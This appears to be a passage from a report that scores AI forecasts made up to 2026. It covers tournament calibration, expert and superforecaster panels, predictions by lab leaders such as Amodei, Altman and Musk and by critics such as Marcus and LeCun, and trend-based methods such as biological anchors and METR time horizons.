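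Some of this accuracy came from errors that cancelled out. Epoch AI reports that the median FrontierMath forecast was about 30% below the eventual score before OpenAI announced o3, and about 10% above it afterwards. The median of all the forecasts was almost exactly right. Later forecasters had learned from o3 that progress was faster than it had looked, but they overcorrected slightly.

About a third of participants also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The table shows how many of those ranges did contain it.

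| Question | Share of 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench | 86.6% |
| OSWorld | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 76.5% |
| Cybench | 70.0% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | 57.7% |

The benchmark figures average 81%, which suggests almost perfect calibration, but the evidence is limited because each row compares more than a hundred ranges with a single outcome. If FrontierMath had ended the year at 75%, which an Epoch AI researcher thought a reasonable forecast in May, most of the ranges might have missed together. The results still contrast sharply with those of earlier contests. The 90% intervals that Hypermind's forecasters gave in 2021 missed the results on both MATH and MMLU, and in 2022 the superforecasters gave three of the four AI outcomes less than a 10% chance.

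Despite the improvement, even forecasters who expected extraordinary things of AI underestimated its revenue. The median forecast was $16 billion, little more than half the actual $30.4 billion, because revenue grew about 4.8-fold during the year.

AI Digest found its participants mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X, so they had chosen to read about AI progress. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had instead recruited established experts and people who had excelled at predicting events such as elections and wars. Nearly three-quarters of AI Digest's participants said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 90% expected this by 2040.

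The results may have improved because forecasters had learned from earlier surprises, or just because a more optimistic group took part. The task was also easier. Participants in 2022 had to forecast about two years ahead on the benchmarks and nearly three on the Olympiad. Those in the 2025 survey forecast one year ahead, and many could see o3's results before they answered.

Optimism may not be the whole explanation, because survey respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no better at forecasting the benchmarks than those who expected them later. Their average score was slightly worse (−0.014 against 0.059), a difference that could easily be chance. But nearly everyone in the survey expected such machines by 2040, so the comparison can't show how sceptics would have done.

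Steinhardt's record offers some direct evidence that forecasters learn from their mistakes. The 2022 MATH result astonished him, he studied what had gone wrong, and a year later his forecasts for the same two benchmarks were well calibrated. Because this covers only one person and two questions, a better test would ask the kinds of people who did badly in 2022 to forecast again with three more years of evidence.

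### Whether the improvement lasted

The Forecasting Research Institute began something close to that test in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy who answer new questions every month, as does a separate group of superforecasters. Most of the superforecasters qualified, as in 2022, by ranking in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a geopolitical tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The experts spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey.

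In the first rounds, the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030. Only 23% of the experts had a central forecast of 90% or more by then. Todd, a panel member, reports that the best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, which passed the median forecast more than four years early.

Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel, but in or after August 2025 he still predicted only 32% for the end of 2026. More than half a year earlier, the AI Digest participants had correctly predicted 40% for the end of 2025. The panel had more information and more distinguished members, but its forecasts for the same benchmark were much less accurate. This suggests that the 2025 survey's results depended heavily on who took part, and that the field as a whole had not learned to expect rapid progress.

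Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel on how AI would score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of problems from programming competitions. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the experts' median forecast as 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Within weeks of the survey closing, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the level the experts had forecast for the end of 2030.

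The benchmark had only 15 hard problems at the time. A reader commented on the institute's article that the four best earlier models had each solved one, and that together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, so its advance was less dramatic than it looks when compared with any single earlier model. Still, three out of 15 is 20%, so a forecaster who only counted the problems that some model had already solved would have predicted a score above the median for 2026. According to Todd, the best score at the end of 2025 was 53%.

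METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that the model can complete with a given success rate. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel predicted the longest horizon at 80% success that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest so far was 1.5 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3.0 for the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was only 18 minutes longer. Todd had predicted six hours, and in October he considered that forecast on track.

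Superforecasters also underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, by contrast, predicted $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year, though he now thinks this may be too high.

A forecast can score well and still leave a planner badly informed. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts, surveyed in August and September 2025, gave a median probability of 60% that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. That condition is easier to meet than the one in the AI Impacts survey, whose median date was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI reached the LEAP milestone in September 2026, which gives the median forecast a Brier penalty of 0.16, better than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.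 But a planner could not have inferred from a 60% chance by 2040 that the result would come within about a year.

The experts also disagreed widely on that question. A quarter of them gave a probability above 81% and another quarter gave one below 30%. Across the panel's questions about quantities, Murphy and colleagues found that differences between experts accounted for about half of the total variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. Consulting a single expert therefore gives an answer that depends heavily on the expert chosen. Choosing by field helps little, because computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave very similar forecasts on average. This similarity also suggests that technical knowledge of AI does not give people a clear view of the next few years.

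In 2022, superforecasters expected much less of AI than experts did. In the panel's first rounds, the two groups mostly agreed, with superforecasters slightly more cautious. By spring 2026, superforecasters expected faster progress than experts on some questions. Their median date for an 80% time horizon of eight hours was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

This change is partly real learning, not just a change in who responded, because estimates also rose among people the institute surveyed twice. In 2025 and again nine months later, participants estimated how much AI would affect society by 2040 on a scale that runs up to 10, an effect as large as the rise of humans. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average rose by 0.20 for experts and by 0.39 for superforecasters. But the same superforecasters also gave the 3.5-hour forecast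 that METR's next result almost reached, so their expectations still lagged behind AI progress even after rising.

Todd describes two mistakes that may explain the delay. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. This is a sensible response to uncertainty, but it produces an underestimate if the new trend holds. He also treated gains in percentage points as equal. At low scores, a rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, just like a rise from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who expects two more points each year will soon be far too low. Todd says his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025.

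Forecasters with strong recent records can still miss, however. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, came third of the 421 participants in the 2025 survey. In mid-January 2026 she made new predictions on similar questions, including one for the time horizon at 50% success. According to *Hurtling through 2026*, that forecast already seemed clearly too conservative by early March.

The panel has also predicted how quickly AI will improve at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares the accuracy of AI systems with that achieved by superforecasters in 2024. In results published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat this standard by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), from Good Judgment, the company that certifies many superforecasters,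 objects that the prediction was less bold than it sounded. Many of those who expected an early win also thought it would mean little, because the questions often concern weather, sport and financial data, and organisers test so many systems that one could pass by chance.

*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the institute had announced that AI systems had probably matched skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench. None of the three dates has failed yet, because the institute announced a probable tie rather than a win. De Neufville, who had written a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, now thinks they are close. In August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus competition also open to people.

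## Predictions by lab leaders and their critics

Tournament forecasters mostly work from public results. The heads of AI companies see new models months before outsiders do, which should help them predict the next few years. But they also attract customers and investors when people have high expectations of AI. Their critics rarely see unreleased models, and many have a reputation as skeptics to protect.

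### Twelve predictions and what became of them

The table lists predictions made from 2015 to 2024 by people who led an AI company, a chip company or a research lab, or who had publicly doubted AI's progress. Each prediction concerns general intelligence, language or office tasks, which excludes Elon Musk's promises about self-driving cars and Hinton's remark about radiologists. Each also has its wording on record and includes a deadline or a flat "never". These conditions don't depend on whether a prediction came true, but the list still favours bold claims, because people repeat those more than cautious ones.

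The third column shows how firmly each speaker committed to the claim.

| Speaker and date | Prediction | Commitment | Deadline | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg, April 2016 | AI better than people at seeing, hearing and language | "Possible" | 2021 to 2026 | Partly right |
| Elon Musk, July 2020 | AI vastly smarter than humans | "I think" | July 2025 | Wrong, too early |
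| Sam Altman, March 2021 | AI reads legal documents and gives medical advice | "Will" | March 2026 | Right, but an easy test |
| Yann LeCun, January 2022 | A model trained only on text can't learn that an object moves with the table under it | "Never" | None | Wrong, too pessimistic |
| Gary Marcus, May 2022 | AI does at most two of five set tasks | Offered a $100,000 bet | 2029 | Open |
| Gary Marcus, December 2022 | GPT-4 still invents facts and reasons unreliably | "Will" | GPT-4's release | Right |
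| Bryan Caplan, January 2023 | AI fails to earn A grades on five of six of his exams | Bet | January 2029 | Almost certainly wrong |
| Dario Amodei, August 2023 | AI seems like a well-educated person in an hour's talk | "Could" | August 2025 to August 2026 | Roughly right on a narrow reading |
| Shane Legg, October 2023 | Artificial general intelligence | 50% | End of 2028 | Open |
| Elon Musk, March 2024 | AI smarter than any single human | "Probably" | End of 2025 | Wrong, too early |
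| Elon Musk, March 2024 | AI smarter than all humans combined | "Probably" | 2029 | Open |
| Jensen Huang, March 2024 | AI passes every test people take | "I'm guessing" | March 2029 | Open |

The company leaders' clear misses came from expecting advances too soon, while the critics' came from expecting too little progress. But both of the leaders' misses were Musk's, and he made nearly the same claim each time, so they amount to little more than one. Only three of the twelve predictions covered periods of three years or less: Musk's for 2025, which was wrong; Marcus's about GPT-4, which was right; and Amodei's.

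In June 2022, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter published a well-known set of nonsense questions that GPT-3 had answered as if they made sense, such as what fried eggs eat for breakfast. Later models handle such questions far better, but this doesn't count as a failed prediction because Hofstadter was describing what GPT-3 did at the time and set no limit on its successors.

### An hour with a well-educated human

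Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that someone might talk to a model "for an hour or so" and find it "basically like a generally well educated human". He thought this "could happen in two or three years" unless companies or governments slowed development for safety.

The narrowest test is whether people can tell the model from a person. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had participants chat with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then decide which was human. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, participants picked it over the real person 73% of the time. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1 56% of the time with the same instructions. They picked GPT-4o, the baseline, 21% of the time, slightly less often than ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s. Whether a model meets Amodei's milestone therefore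 depends partly on how someone instructs it. The chats were also much shorter than the hour in his milestone.

A later experiment came closer to an hour, with games of 30 to 100 minutes. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) had ChatGPT 5.2 pose as a human in Finnish. They expected it to fail because models are trained on much less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the formal written language. In May 2026, 36 judges each questioned one person and the model. At the end, 17 correctly identified the person, 16 mistook the model for the person, and three were too unsure to count either way.

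This is weaker evidence than the length of the games suggests. Judges asked about five questions on average and had to answer another judge's questions at the same time, so nobody had close to an hour of conversation. The model passed if the judges' accuracy didn't differ significantly from chance, which is easier with a small sample. Getting 17 right out of 33 is compatible with a true accuracy of anywhere from about 35% to 67%. Many judges also looked for the wrong signs. When they relied on style, they were wrong more often than right, because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author and the model could write it. They did better when they tested for known weaknesses of language models. A judge who knew the technology well might have identified the model more often.

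On this reading, the milestone arrived roughly when Amodei thought it could. But he also described it as a model that sounds like an educated human "across the board", which is a harder standard. Models in 2026 still had odd gaps, few of which an educated adult has, so a scorer who applies that standard strictly could reasonably judge him wrong. Amodei also said only that the milestone "could" arrive, and a scorer who takes that word literally would count the forecast as neither right nor wrong.

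The verdict on Amodei's date matters less to a safety planner than his caveats. He warned that such a model might not be able to take over most AI research, seriously change the economy or threaten humanity's existence. He gave no date for those more important milestones, saying the timing got "a little murky" after the first one. He thought the basic scaling laws were fairly predictable, but that the "more granular stuff", which people most want to know, was much harder to predict.

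Two and a half years later, Amodei reviewed his own record in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He thought progress had gone about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two", with models moving from the level of a clever school pupil to that of a college student and then to the beginnings of doctoral and professional work. He wasn't sure he would have predicted how far ahead coding would get. A two-year error is small in a forecast about the century, but nearly as long as the whole period covered by a forecast of two to three years.

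### Legal documents and medical advice

Altman, who runs OpenAI, predicted in the essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021) that "computer programs that can think" would be reading legal documents and giving medical advice within five years. He wrote that within a decade they would also do assembly-line work and perhaps become companions.

Taken literally, the five-year part came true, but a forecast of no change would have been just as accurate. In 2021 lawyers already used software that searched contracts for particular clauses, and symptom checkers already gave medical advice of a sort. The words "that can think" make the claim bolder, but there is no agreed test for whether a program can think.

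The *Sam Altman* entry on Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous website that collects failed AI predictions, marks his March 2021 prediction as incorrect on the grounds that no system does the predicted work reliably at a professional standard without human oversight. Altman mentioned neither a professional standard nor the absence of oversight. The entry also counts against him that AI does no assembly-line work, though he gave that until 2031. It gives the five-year deadline as 2025, but five years from March 2021 ends in March 2026.

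A fairer test lies between these two. A reader in 2021 would probably have understood Altman to mean a single general program that could explain an unfamiliar contract in plain language and discuss a patient's symptoms sensibly. GPT-4 could do both when OpenAI released it in March 2023. By that test, Altman was right about the capability, but it arrived three years earlier than he predicted, so someone who relied on his date to prepare for AI medical advice would have started late.

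Given the same facts, the prediction is "trivially true" under the first test, "false" under the second and "true, but too slow" under the third. The third verdict seems the best reading, but a scorer choosing a test in 2026 would already know which verdict each one produces.

### Dates and definitions that move

Leaders often repeat a prediction with a different date or test. In November 2015, Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg wants Facebook to become better than you at hearing* (2015) quoted Zuckerberg as saying that one of Facebook's goals for the next five to ten years was to beat humans at "vision, hearing, language, general cognition". A goal isn't a forecast, since companies set goals they expect to miss. By April 2016, he thought it "possible" to beat humans at the senses and language, BigDATAwire's *AI to Surpass Human Perception in 5 to 10 Years, Zuckerberg Says* (2016) reported.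 He had dropped general cognition, and added that such computers would not necessarily be thinking or "generally better".

The narrower version was fairly accurate. Models came to outscore most people on many language tests, and speech recognition came close to the accuracy of professional transcribers under good conditions. The outcome for vision is less clear. Programs have long sorted photographs into categories more accurately than people do, but models in 2026 still misread simple pictures in ways that few people would.

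Musk moved his dates more often. In July 2020, The Independent reported his view that AI "vastly smarter than humans" was less than five years away. In a post quoted in *Elon Musk* (2024), a news article from that March, he said AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 and than all humans combined by 2029. In an April 2024 interview, he gave two deadlines for AI smarter than any single human, both of which have passed. Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, quotes him as expecting it "around the end of next year". HeraldLIVE's *AI will be smarter than smartest human next year, says Tesla’s Musk* (2024) quotes a looser estimate, "probably next year, within two years".

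However, Musk's forecasts did not always stay the same number of years away, because his predicted dates moved back more slowly than time passed. In the 45 months between July 2020 and April 2024, his date moved by only about six months, though he also made the test easier, from "vastly smarter than humans" to smarter than any one human. His date for AI outdoing all of humanity slipped by about a year between March 2024 and January 2026, when Fortune (2026) quoted him as confident that it would happen "by 2030".

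Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, made his prediction at Stanford University. Lincoln Daily News' *Nvidia CEO says AI could pass human tests in five years* reports him as saying that when artificial general intelligence arrives depends on how people define it. If it means doing well on "every single test that you can possibly imagine", he guessed five years. SIEPR, which hosted him, gives the timing as "in as little as five years" in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang*, which makes 2029 the earliest date rather than the expected one. The claim is easier to refute than to confirm, because one failed test would refute it and nobody can check every test imaginable.

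Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, moved his date least. In a 2011 blog post he described his forecast for human-level AI as a log-normal distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of late dates, with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028. The mode is the single most likely date. For this distribution,

mode = e^(μ − σ²), median = e^μ, mean = e^(μ + σ²/2)

Counting from 2011, the mode is 14 years and the mean is 17, which gives σ ≈ 0.36 and a median of about 16 years. Legg's forecast therefore implies a 50% chance of human-level AI by about the start of 2027, with an 80% range from about 2021 to 2036.

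In October 2023 he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that there was a 50% chance by 2028. He evidently meant the end of 2028, since he joked that someone would tell him in 2029 that he had been wrong. Missing that date would not prove him wrong, because a single 50% forecast can only do better or worse than someone else's.

Legg has since defined the milestone more carefully. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he now applies the 2028 date to minimal AGI, an agent that can handle the mental tasks most people typically do. "Full AGI", which would include exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, would follow three to six years later. Quoting the 2028 date without the definition could therefore misstate his forecast by as much as six years.

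### What the critics got right and wrong

Yann LeCun was both a lab leader and a critic. He was Meta's chief AI scientist in January 2022, when he argued on the Lex Fridman Podcast that text leaves out much of what everyone knows about the physical world. His example was that if you push a table, an object on it moves too. He thought no text explained this, so no model trained on text alone would ever learn it, however powerful. Within about a year, chatbots were answering questions of this sort correctly.

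He could reply that his own example had by then become text on the internet, which is a fair objection for that exact example but not for variations on it. He could also reply that a correct answer isn't the same as understanding, but that turns the prediction into a claim about what goes on inside a model, which no test of capability can settle.

LeCun's broader argument is that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes him multiplying a four-year-old's 16,000 waking hours by the roughly one megabyte a second that the optic nerve carries. The result is close to 10¹⁴ bytes, comparable to the amount of text a person could read in 400,000 years. His argument has not been refuted, but it will probably never be tested, because developers now train most leading models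 on images as well.

In January 2023, Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University who is known for winning public bets, bet the AI researcher Matthew Barnett that no AI would earn A grades on five of six of Caplan's exams by January 2029. He based this six-year forecast on a single model's result, the D that ChatGPT had earned on one of his midterms. GPT-4, the next model, earned an A on the same midterm that March. One exam doesn't formally settle the bet, but the result left Caplan with little hope of winning.

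Marcus, a cognitive scientist and the best-known critic of language models, has a better record because he usually predicts what AI will still fail to do. In December 2022, he wrote that GPT-4 would still make things up and reason unreliably. OpenAI acknowledged both problems in its report on the model three months later. In 2024, he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, on whether AI could do at least eight of ten demanding tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of an unfamiliar film and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. Marcus then predicted that no single system would manage more than four by the end of 2025, and *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review, scored him correct. According to the review, AI could perhaps pass the reading comprehension task by then, but not four of the ten.

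Marcus has a worse record of predicting the upper limit of what AI can do. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics. According to Todd, Marcus called this "pure fantasy", but Schmidt was one of the few people to predict the progress correctly.

Much of the disagreement between Marcus and the company leaders comes from how often each requires a model to succeed before saying it can do a task. If a model gets a task right nine times out of ten, a company can truthfully say that AI can do it, and Marcus can reply just as truthfully that it isn't reliable. Someone deciding whether to trust AI with a hospital's records needs Marcus's standard, but the companies' standard is more appropriate for judging the risk of misuse, because an attacker can often try again.

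### Why leaders' dates come early

Inside knowledge helps in forecasting a few months ahead, but it can also mislead. In early 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He later said this had happened at Anthropic and among many people who used its models. AI Forecast Ledger counts the prediction as a miss, and *2025 in AI predictions* calls it "false in the relevant sense", because the number of lines isn't what matters. Amodei now calls the share of lines "a very weak criterion" and complains that people took him to mean that companies would need 90% fewer engineers. He seems to have known what was about to happen at his own company, but his listeners wanted to know what would happen at other companies.

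Commercial interest would also produce errors in this direction. Huang sells the chips that AI runs on, and Musk was building a rival to OpenAI when he made his 2024 forecasts. But Musk made a similar claim in 2020, three years before he founded xAI. Legg formed his view around 2001, long before DeepMind existed, after reading one of Kurzweil's books. He reasoned that computing power and data would keep growing exponentially, and that during the 2020s developers would be able to train models on more data than a person encounters in a lifetime. LeCun had as much reason as his rivals to promote AI but expected less of it.

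People who think powerful AI is close are more likely to start AI companies. That would make founders more optimistic than average even if they were all sincere, and twelve predictions are too few to distinguish this effect from salesmanship. A planner can correct for the optimism in the same way in either case.

Vague terms help explain why the errors persist, because speakers have little reason to learn from a claim that can't clearly fail. They do less to explain why the predicted dates are too early. There is no agreed test for "smarter than any single human", for example. *2025 in AI predictions* rates Musk's claim "mostly false", but adds that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. By late 2026, AI had solved mathematical problems that every human who tried them had failed to solve, and a determined defender could call that smarter, but no system could outdo the best people at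 every mental task.

### Whether six months means eighteen

Todd found that over the eighteen months to October 2026, company leaders were the only forecasters who were mostly too optimistic, and they were only slightly so. Someone who assumed that anything the leaders promised in six months would take six to eighteen months would have "done pretty well".

As a rough check on the older predictions, the table compares the time each leader gave for an event with the time it took, or with the time that had passed by December 2026 if the event hadn't happened.

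| Prediction | Time given | Time taken | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, legal and medical work | 5 years | About 2 years | 0.4 |
| Amodei, five-minute conversation | 2 to 3 years | 1.6 years | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| Amodei, longer games in Finnish | 2 to 3 years | 2.8 years | 0.9 to 1.4 |
| Musk in 2020, vastly smarter than humans | 5 years | More than 6.4 years | Over 1.3 |
| Musk in 2024, smarter than any single human | 1.8 years | More than 2.7 years | Over 1.5 |

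Legg wrote in a 2011 post, before the period this report covers, that he expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years. He meant a single system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. DeepMind's Gato, which handled images, text, video games and a robot arm but not sound, appeared after a little over ten years, about 1.3 times as long as he had allowed.

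None of this contradicts Todd's rule about delays, but Musk's two predictions can't test it yet. The delay on his 2024 prediction will stay within a factor of three until the middle of 2029, and the delay on his 2020 prediction until 2035. Averaging only the delays that have ended would make the leaders look more accurate than they are, because it would leave out the longest ones.

*2025 in AI predictions* seems to disagree with Todd, finding that predictions about 2025 mostly overestimated progress. Of the twelve it graded, nine were too optimistic, one was too pessimistic, one was partly correct, and only Marcus's was fully correct. The review acknowledges that people who make striking claims about the next year tend to expect a lot of progress. Todd drew largely on surveys and panels, which also include people who expect little.

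A prediction marked "false" may also have been only slightly wrong. One of the nine, posted by Aidan McLau in 2024, gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one nine months after that deadline. The median date given by AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 was about 28 years too late, but no one-year scorecard would have counted it as a miss.

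The rule is most useful for short-range claims. If a company head says something is six months away, the likely range is a year wide, and a team can plan around that. A five-year claim becomes a range of five to fifteen years, and Altman's prediction came true before its range would have begun. The leader's date is therefore a reasonable deadline for a safeguard that takes years to build, but it isn't a safe one because the capability could arrive earlier.

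## Forecasts that extend trends over time

Some forecasters start from a measurement and publish their calculations, whereas company leaders rarely show how they arrived at a date. These forecasters choose an indicator of progress, such as the compute used to train the largest model, and estimate how fast it has been growing. They then project when it will reach a level that they think corresponds to the capability in question. Readers can check each number and, if the date turns out to be wrong, usually find which one caused the error.

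If an indicator starts at x₀ and doubles every d months, its value after t months is

x(t) = x₀ × 2^(t/d)

An indicator that starts at x₀ and doubles every d months reaches a target X after d × log₂(X/x₀) months. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, or five years if each takes six months. The forecaster also has to decide which level of the indicator matters and whether the past growth rate will last, and a mistake in either decision can make the forecast date wrong by years.

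### Biological anchors

The best-known forecast of this kind from before ChatGPT is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy. She estimated when a developer could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Nobody knew how much compute that would take, so Cotra looked for comparisons in biology. If a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a person learns for about 10⁹ seconds (32 years), then one person's learning takes about 10²⁴ operations. At the other extreme, she estimated that all the animal brains in evolutionary history had performed about 10⁴¹ operations. She gave most weight to estimates between these two, which were based on neural networks roughly the size of the brain.

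The lowest and highest estimates of the compute required are 17 powers of ten apart. Even if the compute in the largest training runs grew fourfold every year, it would take 28 years to go from the lowest to the highest. Cotra therefore spread her probability over a wide range of dates, with a median of about 2050.

The forecast was off because of an assumption about algorithms rather than biology. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result, and Cotra assumed that this requirement would halve every two to three years. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate that it halves every eight months for language models. Over ten years, halving every two and a half years cuts the requirement 16-fold, while halving every eight months cuts it about 33,000-fold. The difference is a factor of about 2,000, which is how much the compute used in the largest training runs would grow in five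 and a half years if it quadrupled every year.

Cotra had some evidence for a faster rate. In May 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI estimated that the compute needed to match a famous image-recognition program had halved every 16 months. She chose a slower rate because she expected researchers to improve faster on an established benchmark than on abilities that nobody could yet measure. Her argument was reasonable, but small differences in a growth rate compound over thirty years.

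Her forecast can't be judged yet, because a median of 2050 gives even odds of arrival before or after that year. But in August 2022 she moved the median to 2040. A planner who relied on her medians would have expected 30 years to prepare in 2020 and only 18 two years later.

### Two forecasts written as narratives

In *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, extended trends one year at a time. For each year from 2022 to 2026, he described what he thought would most plausibly follow from the year before. For 2022 he predicted chatbots that were fun to talk to but erratic, and ChatGPT appeared that November. For 2024 he predicted that the largest training run would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Meta's Llama 3.1, released that July, used 3.8 × 10²⁵.

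He was less accurate about when particular skills would arrive. He expected AI to play the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025, but Meta's program Cicero ranked in the top 10% of players in an online league in 2022. He also expected excitement about AI to begin fading in 2024, but investment was growing rapidly that year.

Kokotajlo attached no probabilities to most of the predictions in his scenario, so nobody can give it a Brier score. People also reread it because it did well, so its success is weak evidence that the method works.

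Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, relied more openly on fitted growth rates in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He estimated that training compute was growing by a factor of about 3.2 a year and that better algorithms multiplied this by about 3.2 again, for a total of about tenfold a year. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", his term for letting a model use abilities it already has, for example by giving it tools or more time to think. He concluded that models would outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026 and that artificial general intelligence by 2027 was "strikingly plausible".

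"Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay series, predicted that models would outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026. On tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, they did. The series also called it "strikingly plausible" that models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. That claim is still open, and the wording is too vague to convert into a probability. Aschenbrenner also expected models to improve by thinking for longer, a prediction supported three months later when OpenAI released the first public reasoning model.

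However, he overestimated how fast training runs would grow. At a factor of 3.2 a year from GPT-4, they would have reached about 8 × 10²⁶ operations by mid-2026, but most of that year's Claude models used less than 10²⁶, as Kaplan reported. The big data centres were built roughly on schedule. Aschenbrenner expected one with a power supply of about a gigawatt in 2026, and *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a later forum post, gave the same forecast based on sites already under construction. But single pretraining runs didn't grow with the data centres. Better algorithms and reinforcement learning made up the difference, so the forecast of capabilities held despite the error in training compute.

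### Measuring ability by the length of a task

Compute is a poor indicator when developers keep finding ways to do more with it. Since March 2025 many forecasters have used METR's time horizon instead. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation measures it. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt over a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

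P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here P is the chance that the agent succeeds, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon describes task difficulty, not how long the agent works, since agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can do.

OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. These figures imply a β of about 0.8. If the same curve held at very high reliability, GPT-5's 99% horizon would be about half a minute. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

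An agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length, even at its 50% horizon. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR first estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every seven months since 2019. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post about a 2026 update, METR had also noticed a faster rate in 2024, doubling every three to five months, but had only six data points for it. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* found that several models released in 2025 were one to three months ahead of the seven-month trend. After adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones, METR estimated a doubling time of around three and a half months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model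 capabilities are improving rapidly*, put it at about 3.6 months in November.

Some forecasters expected the faster growth to be temporary. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argued that developers were rapidly raising spending on reinforcement learning, and that growth would return to the old rate once this spending matched spending on pretraining. By then, the trend would have moved forward by less than a year. If time horizons had doubled every seven months from o3, the best model of April 2025, they would have reached about 4 hours in February 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that month was 12 hours, already about 11 months ahead of that trend, and growth had not slowed by November.

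The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The test had only 19 tasks estimated to take people longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of them at least some of the time. METR now warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

The growth rate is more trustworthy than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks.

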